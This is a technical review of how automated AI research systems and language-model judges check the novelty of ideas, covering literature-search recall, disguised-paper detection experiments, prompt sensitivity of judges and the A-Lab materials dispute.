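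The definition of novelty is much more lenient than the search. An idea is novel if it differs from all the retrieved papers in purpose, mechanism or evaluation, combines these in a new way, or applies them in a new domain. Micro-batching could therefore pass even after a perfect search. If every paper on the method is about neural networks, using it to save energy in a recommender system counts as a new application. It may be reasonable to call the whole idea novel, but this rule gives the system no reason to describe the method as known.

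The experts' labels have a related limit. In a first study, two of the researchers judged 51 ideas and sometimes relied on their general knowledge of the field, because the top papers were not always sufficient. In the second study, they used only the papers provided, and they reused 17 ideas for which outside knowledge had affected the verdict. Agreement rose slightly, from 0.64 to 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. However, "novel" in the second study means only "not in these papers", and the researchers excluded the knowledge a person needs to recognise a standard technique.

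### Which checks can stop an idea

Liu and colleagues say that they surveyed 17 systems, and their table describes 16. Sorted by what the novelty judgment can do, these fall into four groups:

| Effect of the judgment | Systems |
|---|---|
| Can block an idea | First AI Scientist, Si and colleagues' pipeline, Chain-of-Ideas, SCI-IDEA, DeepScientist, AI Co-Scientist |
| Leads to a revision | ResearchAgent, SciMON, Idea Novelty Checker |
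| Picks or ranks candidates | Robin, AI-Researcher, VirSci |
| Only advises, or comes after the paper is written | AI Scientist-v2, AutoResearchClaw, Agent Laboratory, CycleResearcher |

The boundaries are rough. For example, the Idea Novelty Checker gives a verdict, but the system around it then replaces part of the idea, and a person can overrule the verdict.

A system's ability to reject ideas does little to ensure novelty unless it also searches for prior work. Google's AI Co-Scientist discards hypotheses at a quick first review, which relies on what the model remembers. A later, fuller review searches the web but uses the known work it finds as a comparison. In the DeepScientist paper, the system evaluates a new hypothesis against the archive of its own findings, which would not reveal that another laboratory had published it. The released prompts are stricter and require a review of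 at least five close papers and a statement of the closest prior work.

Some systems only compare candidates with each other, which can help set priorities but cannot show that every candidate is already known. AI-Researcher asks a model to pick the most novel of five ideas with its search tools switched off, and it picks one even if all five are known. Robin ranks drug candidates and similar hypotheses by comparing them in pairs, with novelty as one of five criteria, and leaves the final choice to people in the laboratory.

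### The AI Scientist after 2024

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) moved the literature search in the AI Scientist-v2 to an earlier stage. At each step of idea generation, the model can either search Semantic Scholar or finalize its proposal, and it is prompted to search at least once before finalizing. Between steps, the model reflects on the proposal's quality, novelty and feasibility and revises it based on what it found.

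Yamada and colleagues argue that searching the literature while developing an idea leads to better-informed ideas than checking at the end. They have a point, since the search results can still change the proposal. But the model never has to decide whether the idea is new. It puts what it finds in a "Related Work" paragraph, and a person chooses which idea to run. The reflection prompt also includes an instruction to "stick to the spirit of the original idea" unless there are glaring problems, which does not encourage the model to drop an idea that turns out to be known.

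The version that Lu and colleagues published in *Nature* in March 2026 includes both designs. When people supply starting code, the system keeps the ten-round filter. In the newer mode, which starts without code, a stronger model (OpenAI's o3) searches academic databases while generating ideas, to find gaps and avoid rediscovering existing work. The paper does not report how often either mode proposes something already known.

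The manuscript that passed peer review came from the mode without starting code. It was one of three that the researchers submitted to a workshop. They chose the three based on whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code ran and implemented the idea correctly, and whether the formatting was right. Novelty was not one of these criteria, though it may have influenced the earlier rounds of selection, where the researchers kept the outputs that looked most promising.

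### When a search finds nothing

Nearly all the checks that search the literature treat the absence of a match as evidence of novelty. The AI Scientist's prompt makes this rule explicit. Chain-of-Ideas passes an idea when its search returns nothing, and Si and colleagues' filter passes one when none of its comparisons finds a match. The Idea Novelty Checker tests whether an idea differs from "all retrieved papers", which is trivially true if the search retrieved the wrong ones.

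A simple calculation shows how much depends on the search. Suppose exactly one paper contains a known idea. Let *r* be the chance that the search finds it and *c* the chance that the model recognises the match once it has the paper. The known idea gets the label "novel" with probability

1 − *r* × *c*

If *r* is 60% and *c* is 90%, the result is 46%. Perfect comparison would reduce it only to 40%, because the model cannot recognise a paper it is not given.

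Suppose half the ideas going into the check are new, and the check never rejects a new one. Out of 200 ideas, it passes all 100 new ones and 46 known ones, so 68% of the ideas labeled "novel" are new. If the search finds the right paper only 10% of the time, 91 known ideas pass, and the figure falls to 52%. The label is then almost uninformative, since half the ideas were new to begin with. Because known ideas pass when the search misses the right paper, a search that fails completely produces more "novel" ideas than one that works.

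The obvious remedy is to allow a third answer, such as "the search was inadequate", when the system finds no closely related work. New ideas nearly always have some related work, so a search that finds none more likely used the wrong terms than showed that none exists. DeepScientist's requirement to name the closest prior work is a step in this direction. It would not guarantee that the system had found the right paper, but a reader who knew the field could see immediately if it had not.

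### Checking the idea but not the paper

Most of these novelty checks run before the experiments. In the first AI Scientist, the text checked includes an experiment outline of only two to four sentences. The system may then run up to five experiments, changing its plan after each one, and write a paper with claims that were not in the outline and were never checked for novelty.

"Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", a paper that Lu and colleagues examined closely in 2024, proposed improving a diffusion model by giving it two branches, one for the overall structure of the data and one, working on an enlarged input, for local detail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched the literature and labelled the idea novel. But the code did not fully implement the idea, because it used only the first two dimensions of the enlarged input. The original input had the same number, so the enlargement had no real effect.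 Lu and colleagues concluded that the finished network resembled a mixture of experts, a well-known design in which a model learns how much weight to give each of several sub-networks. They suggested that a supervisor might redirect the project to study that design in diffusion models.

The proposal for "dual-scale denoising" passed the novelty check, but the system built something closer to a mixture of experts. A search for the proposal's term was unlikely to find the literature on mixtures of experts, and there was little reason to look for it until the code made the similarity clear.

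The AI Scientist searches again for works to cite when it writes the paper, but this search cannot stop the paper. If it found the same method in an earlier publication, the system could add a citation and leave the claim of novelty in place. Finally, the automated reviewer reads the finished text. It gave the dual-scale paper the top mark for originality and listed the "novel approach" among its strengths, though it recommended rejection on other grounds.

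Agent Laboratory and CycleResearcher also judge finished papers, but their reviewing models rely on what they learned in training, and CycleResearcher's review form has no entry for novelty. A second novelty check on the finished paper would be cheap. Liu and colleagues paid about four cents per proposal to call the Chain-of-Ideas judge, while a complete paper from the first AI Scientist cost $10 to $15.

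## Why a literature search can miss existing work

Rechecking a finished paper for novelty would help only if the search found the relevant prior work. Using language models from 2024, Gupta and Pruthi measured how often that happens by disguising known papers as new proposals and counting how many of the copies each detector caught.

### 480 disguised papers

Gupta and Pruthi chose 480 papers, 40 on each of twelve topics in language-model research. From each paper's title and abstract, GPT-4o wrote a proposal with the same substance in different terms. They instructed it to disguise the source so well that an expert would not see through the disguise even when comparing the two texts directly. They used GPT-4o because Claude 3.5 Sonnet refuses such requests.

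Both models then acted as detectors. In one condition they received the source paper along with the proposal, in another they had only their memory, and in a third they could search Semantic Scholar. These are the shares of copies they recognised:

| Condition | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Source paper supplied | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| Memory alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |
| Semantic Scholar search | 51.3% | 68.5% |

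The search condition followed the filter in Si and colleagues' pipeline, with a smaller budget. The model wrote queries, using the results of earlier queries to write later ones, until it had 50 papers or had run five rounds. It then scored the papers for relevance and compared the ten most relevant with the proposal, one at a time.

Gupta and Pruthi also tried two existing tools, but on only 36 of the proposals, three per topic, because each submission took manual work. OpenScholar is an academic search system with a store of 45 million open-access papers, and Turnitin is a commercial service that looks for copied text. Neither caught any of the copies. Turnitin's failure is unsurprising, since the prompt had told GPT-4o to avoid overlapping text. OpenScholar's is more worrying because the system searches by meaning as well as by keyword. Since it caught none of the 36, its true detection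 rate on such proposals is probably below about 8%.

OpenScholar and Turnitin did little better on real output. Gupta and Pruthi gave them the AI-generated documents with confirmed copying or heavy borrowing. OpenScholar suggested four or five related papers for each document but included the actual source for only one, and Turnitin found none of the sources.

Gupta and Pruthi argue that their disguised proposals were easier to catch than real ones, because each came from a single paper and added little to it. Their argument is supported by a proposal based on LongRecipe, a method for training language models to handle long texts. GPT-4o called its version "Contextual Horizons" and renamed the components, but it kept the numbers: training on 30% of the target length, more than 85% less computing, an extension from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and one day on a single 80-gigabyte processor. Claude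 found the paper and cited the identical figures as evidence of copying. A new proposal from an AI research system has no results yet, so it seldom contains such clues. However, most such systems do not ask their models to hide a source, so the copying in the test may have been better disguised than usual.

### Why retrieval looks like the weaker step

The success rate drops by 20 to 38 percentage points when the model has to find the source itself, and Gupta and Pruthi conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck.

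As before, the check catches a copy with probability *r* × *c*, where *r* is the probability of finding the source and *c* is the probability of recognising it once found. If *c* is the catch rate when the source is supplied, a rough estimate of *r* is 51.3/88.8, or 58%, for Claude and 68.5/89.0, or 77%, for GPT-4o. Claude would then catch 58% of the copies instead of 51% if only its comparison were perfect, and 89% if only its search were. The corresponding figures for GPT-4o are 77% and 89%, so better retrieval would help both models more than better comparison, although the difference is smaller for GPT-4o.

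This estimate assumes that a model recognises the source equally well when it appears among ten search results, and that it never flags a copy because of some other, similar paper. The estimate also counts a source as "not retrieved" if the search found it but the relevance scoring dropped it from the top ten, because the experiment doesn't separate this from the search missing the source entirely. The experiment doesn't give a false-alarm rate either, since all 480 proposals were copies.

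Gupta and Pruthi took the 480 papers from those that the idea generator had retrieved through Semantic Scholar, so the sources were all in the index. The failures must therefore have come from the wording of the queries, the ranking of the results or the limit on searching. In ordinary use, a check can also miss work because its index does not contain it.

### Different words for the same method

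The vocabulary problem that Shahid and colleagues designed their checker to solve was deliberate in the disguised proposals, but it also arises unintentionally when fields use different names for the same method. For example, Tai's method for calculating the area under a glucose curve is known in calculus as the trapezoidal rule. A search for ways to calculate that area will mostly return work on diabetes, and a calculus textbook need not mention glucose, so someone who doesn't already know the rule's name is likely to miss it.

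Searching by embeddings should help in principle, but OpenScholar has 237 million embedded passages and caught none of the 36 copies. A query could also describe the operation without any field's vocabulary, for example "add up the areas of strips under a curve". A language model could easily write several such descriptions, but the experiment with the 480 papers did not test whether they would raise the catch rate.

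### Ranking by topic

Even a search that finds the right paper may rank it too low. Most checks compare the idea with only the top ten or so results, which the search engine ranks by overall similarity. If the idea is a standard technique applied to recommender systems, those results can all be papers about recommender systems, and the paper that describes the technique is left out.

The way Gupta and Pruthi used OpenScholar may have made this worse. In their automated test on real documents, they gave it the title, problem statement, motivation and method, and the first three mostly describe the topic. They instead told human experts to summarise only the proposed method and ask OpenScholar for prior work on that, describing the tool as "sometimes quite useful" for finding plagiarism. They did not compare the two kinds of query, though this would be easy to do. The method-only query seems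 better suited to finding a mechanism.

*SciNet* (2026) found that search systems poorly handle requests that go beyond topic, such as finding the most novel or most disruptive papers in an area. Disruptive papers are roughly those that later authors cite in place of earlier work. The best system put 1.47% of the most novel papers and 4.71% of the most disruptive ones in its first 50 results. These figures do not carry over to novelty checks, which look for a particular method rather than an outstanding paper, but they are a reason to doubt that a search tool will sort papers by anything other than subject just because it is prompted to.

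### Stopping too soon

The original filter allowed ten rounds of queries and 100 papers, twice as many as the test with disguised papers, so some of that test's failures may be due to its shorter search. If each round independently had a 20% chance of finding the source, five rounds would find it 67% of the time and ten would find it 89% of the time. The rounds are unlikely to be independent, though, because the model words each query based on earlier results, so a search that starts with the wrong vocabulary may keep using it for all ten rounds.

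Following citations can help find work that a keyword search misses. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) describes a pipeline that reads a full paper, writes keyword queries, follows citation links from the results and then ranks all the papers it has collected. Its recall, the share of relevant papers it finds, was about ten times that of a plain search through the same kind of scholarly database. Citations can also link papers that use different terms, since an author who cites a paper from another field has already recognized that it is related to their own.

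The gain may be smaller for a novelty check that runs before the experiments, because the pipeline starts from a complete paper and expands its bibliography, whereas a new idea is often just a few sentences with no references. This is another reason to repeat the check on the finished manuscript, although a short reference list would leave the pipeline with few references to expand.

### Techniques that no abstract mentions

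Most of the checks described so far rely on titles and abstracts, which makes them particularly poor at recognising methods that everyone in a field knows. An abstract has room for what is new in a paper but little room for the standard techniques it uses. Gradient accumulation, for example, may appear as a setting in the code and a line in the methods section. Software documentation such as Forgather's covers it, but Semantic Scholar indexes papers, not documentation. Textbook chapters also have no abstracts for a search to retrieve.

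The test with 480 papers provides little evidence about this problem. GPT-4o wrote each disguised proposal from a title and an abstract, so every copied method had an abstract describing it. Some benchmarks for search tools have the same limitation. *ScholarQuest* (2026), which measures how many relevant papers a search agent finds, uses a collection of preprints with abstracts. An agent could find every paper in that collection without looking in a textbook or a code repository.

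Searching passages inside papers, as OpenScholar and Shahid and colleagues' checker do, should help, but only for papers whose text is in the index. Even then, a methods section may describe a technique without naming it. A simpler test for standard techniques is to ask a model or a practitioner whether the method is common knowledge in the field before searching for any particular paper. Relying on memory worked badly in the detector experiment, but the task there was to recognise recent papers in disguise, and textbook methods should be easier to recognise.

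### The A-Lab's new compounds

A dispute in materials science shows the risk of relying on a database to decide what is new. The A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Berkeley, uses robots to mix and heat powders and measure the products with X-rays. Machine-learning models interpret the measurements and choose the next recipe. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that the lab had made 41 novel compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted.

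The A-Lab does not write papers or propose research topics, but the researchers chose its targets with a similar novelty check:

1. They took compounds from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures, that it marked as "theoretical". The label means that the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a catalogue of known structures with about 200,000 entries, does not contain them.
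2. They removed compositions that appeared in a set of recipes extracted by software from more than 24,000 publications.
3. They removed compositions listed in a handbook of inorganic substances.

This check was more thorough than many in AI research systems, but Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that none of the compounds was new.

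A database search can miss a known compound because of how its atoms are arranged. In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions, while in a disordered one, two elements share a set of positions at random. The Materials Project contains only ordered structures, because its calculations cannot represent a position that is part magnesium and part nickel. If chemists already know the disordered form of a compound, the computed ordered version can still look new because it has no exact match among catalogued compounds. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD) also lacks many known compounds, especially disordered ones.

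Mg₃NiO₄ is a simple case. The Materials Project predicted an ordered crystal, but chemists had long been making random mixtures of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide in any proportion. The size of the repeating unit in these mixtures changes steadily with the composition, from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.1718 for pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab's sample measured 4.20311, so its share of nickel was about

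(4.214 − 4.20311) / (4.214 − 4.1718) = 0.26

or roughly one nickel atom for every three of magnesium, as in the formula. The composition was therefore right, but it would be the same with or without ordering. An ordered crystal should also have produced extra peaks in the X-ray pattern, and these were missing. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the laboratory had made one of the familiar mixtures.

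They found the same kind of problem, a known disordered compound and no evidence of the predicted order, in 24 of the 36 compounds that the paper classed as full successes. Three of the 36 were already in the ICSD in the same form. Five of the compounds were lead-antimony oxides that other chemists had reported in disordered form in 1985 and 1986. These oxides are related to Naples Yellow, a pigment whose variants the ancient Egyptians used. They also questioned how the products were identified, since the proposed structure fitted the X-ray data very poorly in 18 cases.

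The researchers later compiled a list of earlier reports, and their supplement shows several ways in which a search could miss one:

- One target was CaCo(PO₃)₄. A 1990 paper on pigments describes a series with the formula Co₂₋ₓCaₓP₄O₁₂, which is the same composition when *x* is 1. The list gives no database code for it.
- Ba₆Na₂V₂Sb₂O₁₇ appears in a table inside a 2003 paper, whose title gives a general formula with letters in place of some of the elements.
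- The report closest to Ba₉Ca₃La₄(Fe₄O₁₅)₂ is a 1992 paper in German, which writes the formula with half as many atoms of each element. A 1988 paper in French describes a compound very close to another target.

The German and French papers both have ICSD codes, so language alone cannot explain why the screening missed them, though it could well matter in a text search with English keywords. For a few targets, such as CaNi(PO₃)₄, the researchers found no earlier report.

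In January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published an *Author Correction*. They now describe the materials as "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science", and they changed "novel materials" in the title to "inorganic materials". They removed one compound that was not new even to the platform, because the training data had contained it. After reanalysing the X-ray data by hand, they stood by 36 of the remaining 40 successes and called the other four inconclusive.

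This largely settles the question of novelty, but not the quality of the original analysis. Under the corrected paper's standard, a synthesis is successful if the product is an ordered or partially disordered version of the target, whereas Leeman and colleagues wanted evidence of the ordered structure that would have made it new. The looser standard allows the laboratory to succeed by making a compound that chemists have known for decades. That is still useful evidence about automated synthesis, the other purpose of the experiment. The original claim remains in the PubMed Central copy, where a one-line summary still credits the A-Lab with 41 novel compounds.

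Other gaps in coverage have more mundane causes. Patents usually sit in separate databases, and many theses are available only from a university's own repository. A paper index may list a book's title without including its text, and a paywall can limit a search tool to the abstract. The experiments above do not measure how much prior work a novelty check misses for these reasons. A system could at least report which kinds of source it searched, so readers would know that "no match" meant, for example, no match among English abstracts.

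### How much search agents find

More recent tests have measured the recall of "deep research" agents, programs that search the web over many steps and write a report. In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) collected 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models. They gave seven agents only the topic of each survey and counted how many of the survey's cited papers each agent found. OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 20.92%, or an average of 11 of the about 53 papers per survey in the test set. Gemini found 15.23%, Grok 12.82%, and the other four less than 7% each.

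Zhang and colleagues then tried three newer agents with a somewhat different description of the topics. The best recall was 25.14%, and the gains came mainly from listing more papers, many of them irrelevant. *WisPaper* (2025), which describes a dedicated academic search engine, reports a similar figure of 22.26% on the same benchmark.

The agents did not seem to follow references well. In 119 of the 504 runs with the original seven agents, the agent found the survey that the test was based on, and that survey's reference list contained every paper the agent was supposed to find.

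An agent that scores low here might still be able to check novelty. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* argues that reference lists are a flawed standard because people also cite software and foundational papers that are not about the specific topic. This objection applies less to *TaxoBench*, where each paper had a place in the survey's classification, but even experts would not all choose the same 53 papers.

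The tasks also differ. A survey writer wants everything important on a topic, while a novelty check may need just one paper and can search for a specific method. This difference probably explains some of the gap between the 21% to 25% here and the 58% to 77% that the detector experiment implies for older models. A test closer to novelty checking would have one right answer per query. *SAGE* (2026) partly follows this design, with 600 short questions across four broad fields and exactly one correct document for each. Adding disguised wording would bring it much closer to a novelty check.

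### What an empty search is worth

An empty search should lower the probability that an idea is known, and the detector experiment gives a rough estimate of how much. Suppose 24% of generated ideas are known, the share that experts confirmed in Gupta and Pruthi's sample, and that the check never rejects a new idea. Out of 1,000 ideas, 240 are known and 760 are new.

GPT-4o with a search tool caught 68.5% of copies. At that rate it would stop 164 of the known ideas and let 76 through. Since all 760 new ideas also pass, 76 of the 836 that remain are known, or about 9%. At Claude's rate of 51.3%, 117 of 877 are known, or about 13%. In general, if a share *p* of ideas is known and the check catches a share *s* of those, the share of known ideas among those that pass is

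*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

The result depends heavily on both numbers:

| Known ideas caught | Known among those that pass, if 24% were known at first | The same, if 50% were known at first |
|---|---|---|
| 89% (the source always turns up) | 3% | 10% |
| 68.5% | 9% | 24% |
| 51.3% | 13% | 33% |
| 4% | 23% | 49% |

These figures would be worse if the check also rejected some new ideas. If it rejected a fifth of them in the 68.5% case, the share of passing ideas that are already known would rise from 9% to 11%.

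The 24% is a rough figure, based on 50 documents that had already passed a check. Most came from Si and colleagues' pipeline, and its filter's low rejection rate is a more serious problem. Out of 1,000 proposals, a check that removes 1% rejects 10 and passes 990. If 24% of those 990 are known, about 238 known ideas got through. Even if all 10 rejected proposals were known, the check caught only 10 of 248, or 4%.

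That is far below the 51.3% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved on the disguised papers, although the same model ran the real check with twice the search budget. The two figures are not fully comparable, because some of the 50 documents came from another system. The experts also counted proposals that combined two or three earlier papers, which a check for a single matching paper is not designed to catch. Still, only very large differences would close the gap, so the figures support Gupta and Pruthi's view that the test cases were easier than real ones. If the true detection rate is near 4%, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability that an idea is known by about one percentage point.

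A second search can help only if it is likely to find what the first one missed. Two independent searches that each catch 68.5% of known ideas would together reduce the share of known ideas among those that pass both to 3%. Two searches that use the same index and similar keywords will tend to miss the same papers, so the second adds very little. Searching full texts, or having somebody from another field word the search, is a better use of the effort.

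## How reliably language models judge novelty

Once a search finds the right paper, AI research systems usually use a language-model judge, a model prompted for a verdict or a score, to compare the new idea with it. In Gupta and Pruthi's experiment, both models recognised about 89% of the disguised copies when given the source paper, but each of those proposals copied one whole paper. Most ideas overlap with earlier work only in part, and judges are much less reliable at deciding whether the rest is a meaningful contribution.

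### Labels taken from peer reviews

Testing how well a language model judges novelty requires ideas whose novelty someone has already assessed. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) took such ideas from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to find the passages where reviewers affirmed or disputed that a contribution was new. A doctoral student checked 50 of these passages and agreed with the model on 47.

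A submission counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted it with a rating in the top tenth of its research area. It counted as less novel if most reviewers disputed its originality, none affirmed it, and the conference rejected it with a rating in the bottom tenth. This gave 154 novel ideas and 145 less novel ones. The judges saw only abstracts, without the results, because a generated idea has no results.

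The researchers built two sets from these. The human-only set compares the 154 novel ideas with the 145 less novel ones. The mixed set compares the same 154 novel ideas with 154 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was given only the name of a research area and an instruction to generate a novel idea. No reviewer had seen the generated ideas, so labeling them less novel assumes that one quick attempt by an older model is less original than a top conference paper. A computer science professor tested this assumption on 30 pairs without knowing which idea was which. The professor chose the human idea in all 30, including 25 where the best judge had preferred the generated idea or otherwise failed to choose the human one.

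The six judges were GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 from Anthropic. For a single verdict, the judge decided whether one idea was novel enough for a top conference. For a paired verdict, it picked the more novel of two ideas from the same research area. A model's answers vary from call to call, so each single verdict was the majority of three calls, and each paired verdict combined six calls, three with the ideas in each order. An even split counted as a tie.

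The standard prompt defines novelty and warns against crediting haphazard mixtures of known methods. Counting ties as failures, judges using this prompt chose the right idea in 74% to 84% of the human pairs and 40% to 86% of the mixed pairs. These scores are modest, since the ideas in each pair came from opposite ends of the scale.

### One sentence about reviewers

The results changed a great deal with the prompt. What one might call the reviewer prompt told the judge that reviewers for a top AI conference had judged one idea novel and the other not, and asked which one that was. The plain prompt left out this sentence and asked which idea was novel. These are the scores on the mixed pairs, with a tie counted as half:

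| Judge | Standard prompt | Reviewer prompt | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.1% | 66.2% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.1% | 95.5% | 77.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 100% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 66.6% | 82.5% | 60.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.3% | 84.4% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5% | 94.8% | 45.8% |

If ties count as failures instead, GPT-5.4 drops 52.6 points, from 93.5% to 40.9%, when the sentence is removed. The removal changed 55.8% of its verdicts.

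The reviewer prompt improved the judges' scores only when one of the ideas was generated. On the human pairs, it changed no judge's score by more than 1.3 points from the standard prompt. This suggests that the prompt helped the judges guess which idea came from a real conference paper, rather than simply making them better judges. To test whether writing style was responsible, Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote every idea as a short plan with a purpose and a mechanism. The gap grew, and GPT-5.4 fell to 22.1% with the plain prompt. Style is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a real paper may also describe a more specific method, and the rewriting would preserve that.

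Other changes to the prompt helped some judges and hurt others. Without the warning about haphazard mixtures, Sonnet 4.5's single verdicts on the mixed set improved by 12.7 points, while Opus 4.5's worsened by 8.2. In paired verdicts, removing the warning hurt all six judges on the mixed set and had less effect on the human set. Perhaps generated ideas are more often haphazard mixtures, which would fit the preference for synthesis that Chen and colleagues measured.

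Developers often use language models as judges to claim that one idea generator is more original than another. In one such test, Sonnet 4.5 preferred Opus 4.5's ideas to its own in 38.3% of pairs with the standard prompt and 66.9% with the reviewer prompt. A developer who tried both prompts could report only the more favorable figure, and readers would have no way to tell.

### More reasoning and purpose-built checkers

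Lowering the judges' reasoning effort from high to low usually made little difference, and it reduced their performance by at most 7 points. GPT-5.4's single verdicts improved by about 6 points.

The score for single verdicts is macro-F1, which needs a short explanation. For each label, precision is the share of ideas given that label that deserve it, and recall (here applied to labels instead of search results) is the share of ideas deserving the label that get it. The two combine into

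F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for "novel" and the F1 for "not novel". Suppose ten of twenty ideas are novel, and a judge labels five ideas "novel", four of them correctly. Precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.4, so F1 is 0.53. Of the 15 ideas it labels "not novel", nine deserve it, which gives an F1 of 0.72. The macro-F1 is 0.63. A judge that called all twenty ideas novel would be right half the time but would score only 0.33, because its F1 for "not novel" is zero. One point of macro-F1 is 0.01.

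Sternlicht and colleagues ran two purpose-built novelty checkers, the AI Scientist's search loop and the Idea Novelty Checker, on the same ideas, each with Opus 4.6 and with GPT-5.4. The cheapest simple prompt, with low reasoning effort and no search, beat both by 8 to 29 points in every comparison. With Opus 4.6, the prompt cost about $2.50 for a whole set of ideas, while the AI Scientist's loop cost about $80. Several of the researchers had designed the Idea Novelty Checker, so they are unlikely to have wanted this result.

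The checkers also erred in different directions. The Idea Novelty Checker did much better on novel ideas than on the others, probably because its lenient definition of novelty leads it to pass too many ideas. The AI Scientist's loop with GPT-5.4 rejected most of the novel ideas, so its F1 for "novel" was below 0.3.

Some of the gap probably comes from different definitions of novelty. The simple prompt described the standard behind the labels, which was novelty at the level of a conference such as ICLR. The checkers kept their own instructions, which are closer to a test of whether earlier papers already contain the idea. A dull mixture of known methods can fall short of ICLR's standard even if no earlier paper contains it. The checkers may therefore be somewhat better at finding prior work than these scores suggest.

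### How retrieved papers mislead

When the judges received five abstracts of related work with each idea, some improved by up to 16 points, while others stayed about the same or got worse. A search tool helped a great deal in the experiment with disguised papers because each copy had one source, and finding that source was enough to show the paper wasn't new. Many of the ICLR verdicts depend on whether a contribution is large enough, which no single abstract can settle.

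On the mixed set, 22 of GPT-5.4's single verdicts went from correct to wrong when it saw the abstracts. Sternlicht and colleagues read ten such cases, selected because all three calls agreed both before and after the abstracts were added, and found errors in both directions.

One submission combined two known ways of measuring how far apart two probability distributions are. Without the abstracts from the literature search, GPT-5.4 described the measures as old but called the result "a genuinely new synthesis", and the human reviewers also considered the combination novel. When given the search results, which included papers on each measure, GPT-5.4 matched the parts to the papers one by one and dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". Its first assessment had already recognized the measures as old, so the papers added little information, but they changed how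 much weight it gave to the combination.

The opposite error involved ChemoSense, a generated proposal to represent tastes and smells by linking them to images, language, sound and molecular structure. Judging from memory, GPT-5.4 rejected it as "a broad composition of known components". The search then found five papers on subjects such as predicting smells from molecules and matching recipes to pictures. None covered the whole proposal, and the judge concluded it was novel.

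The prompt used with the abstracts probably contributed, because it defined novelty "in relation to the provided related work". A judge that applies this definition literally would assess novelty only against the five abstracts, rather than the whole literature.

A newer model with a search tool is not automatically a better judge of novelty. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than any of the six judges, its highest reasoning setting and unlimited searches of a large preprint server. Its prompt did not limit novelty to the papers provided. The model reached a macro-F1 of 0.78 on the mixed set, 11 points behind Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, at ten times the cost. Because the model and the search both changed, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of searching. Opus 4.6 might also have had a slight advantage because it had edited the human abstracts to remove their results.

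### Questions that impress judges but not experts

In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) tested language models as judges of research questions, which are easier to assess than full proposals because they involve no method. Their benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions that language models reconstructed from 746 recent computer science papers. Six models read the earlier work behind each question and wrote five questions of their own. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro then scored all the questions from 0 to 3 on originality, on non-obviousness and on how well they addressed a gap in the literature.

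The judges rated GPT-5.5's best question higher for non-obviousness than the authors' question, with averages of 2.08 and 1.55. Both judges put GPT-5.5's best question above the authors' in 27.2% of cases when they scored the questions separately, and in 49.1% when they scored them side by side.

Two experts then compared GPT-5.5's best question with the authors' in 50 cases, without knowing which was which. These are the preferences on non-obviousness, the only criterion that the experts judged:

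| Evaluator | GPT-5.5's question | Authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The design somewhat exaggerates the judges' preference because it compares the best of five generated questions with a single human one. A judge that ranked all six at random would put a generated question first five times out of six (83%), about the same as Gemini's figure. But random ranking would not explain why the experts tended to prefer the human question.

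The experts' judgments are also a less reliable standard than the table suggests. The experts agreed in 60% of cases, but two people choosing independently with the frequencies above would agree in about 49%. Their overall preference for the authors' questions is therefore better supported than their judgment of any particular pair.

The experts said many generated questions were narrow and stayed too close to one of the background papers. The judges could detect this when the prompt asked about it directly. They rated the authors' question as less tied to its sources in 82% and 90% of the 50 cases, although they had given the same questions lower marks for non-obviousness. Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that narrowness strongly influences what experts consider novel. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the judges' narrowness scores favoured the same question as the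 first expert in up to 76% of cases, when about 71% would be expected simply because both usually favoured the authors' question. Agreement with the second expert was no better than chance.

### Good reasons, wrong scores

RINoBench tests finer distinctions, on a scale from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative"). In *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026), the judges scored 277 test ideas from a collection of 1,381 and explained their scores. They received the titles and abstracts of about 25 related works with each idea. The ideas came from ICLR submissions of 2022 and 2023, when reviewers still rated novelty on a numerical scale, and Schopf and Färber kept only papers whose reviewers roughly agreed.

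GPT-5 had the highest macro-F1 of the seven models, at 17.2 out of 100, below the roughly 18.5 expected from choosing scores at random. Macro-F1 gives each of the five possible scores equal weight, however rare it is. The models' scores differed from the reviewers' by about one point on average, but a program that always answered 3 would have an average error of 0.86, smaller than any model's.

None of the models correctly identified an idea as "not novel", the verdict that matters most for a known method. They mostly answered 3 or 4. The test set contained only 15 ideas that were not novel, but seven models judged each one.

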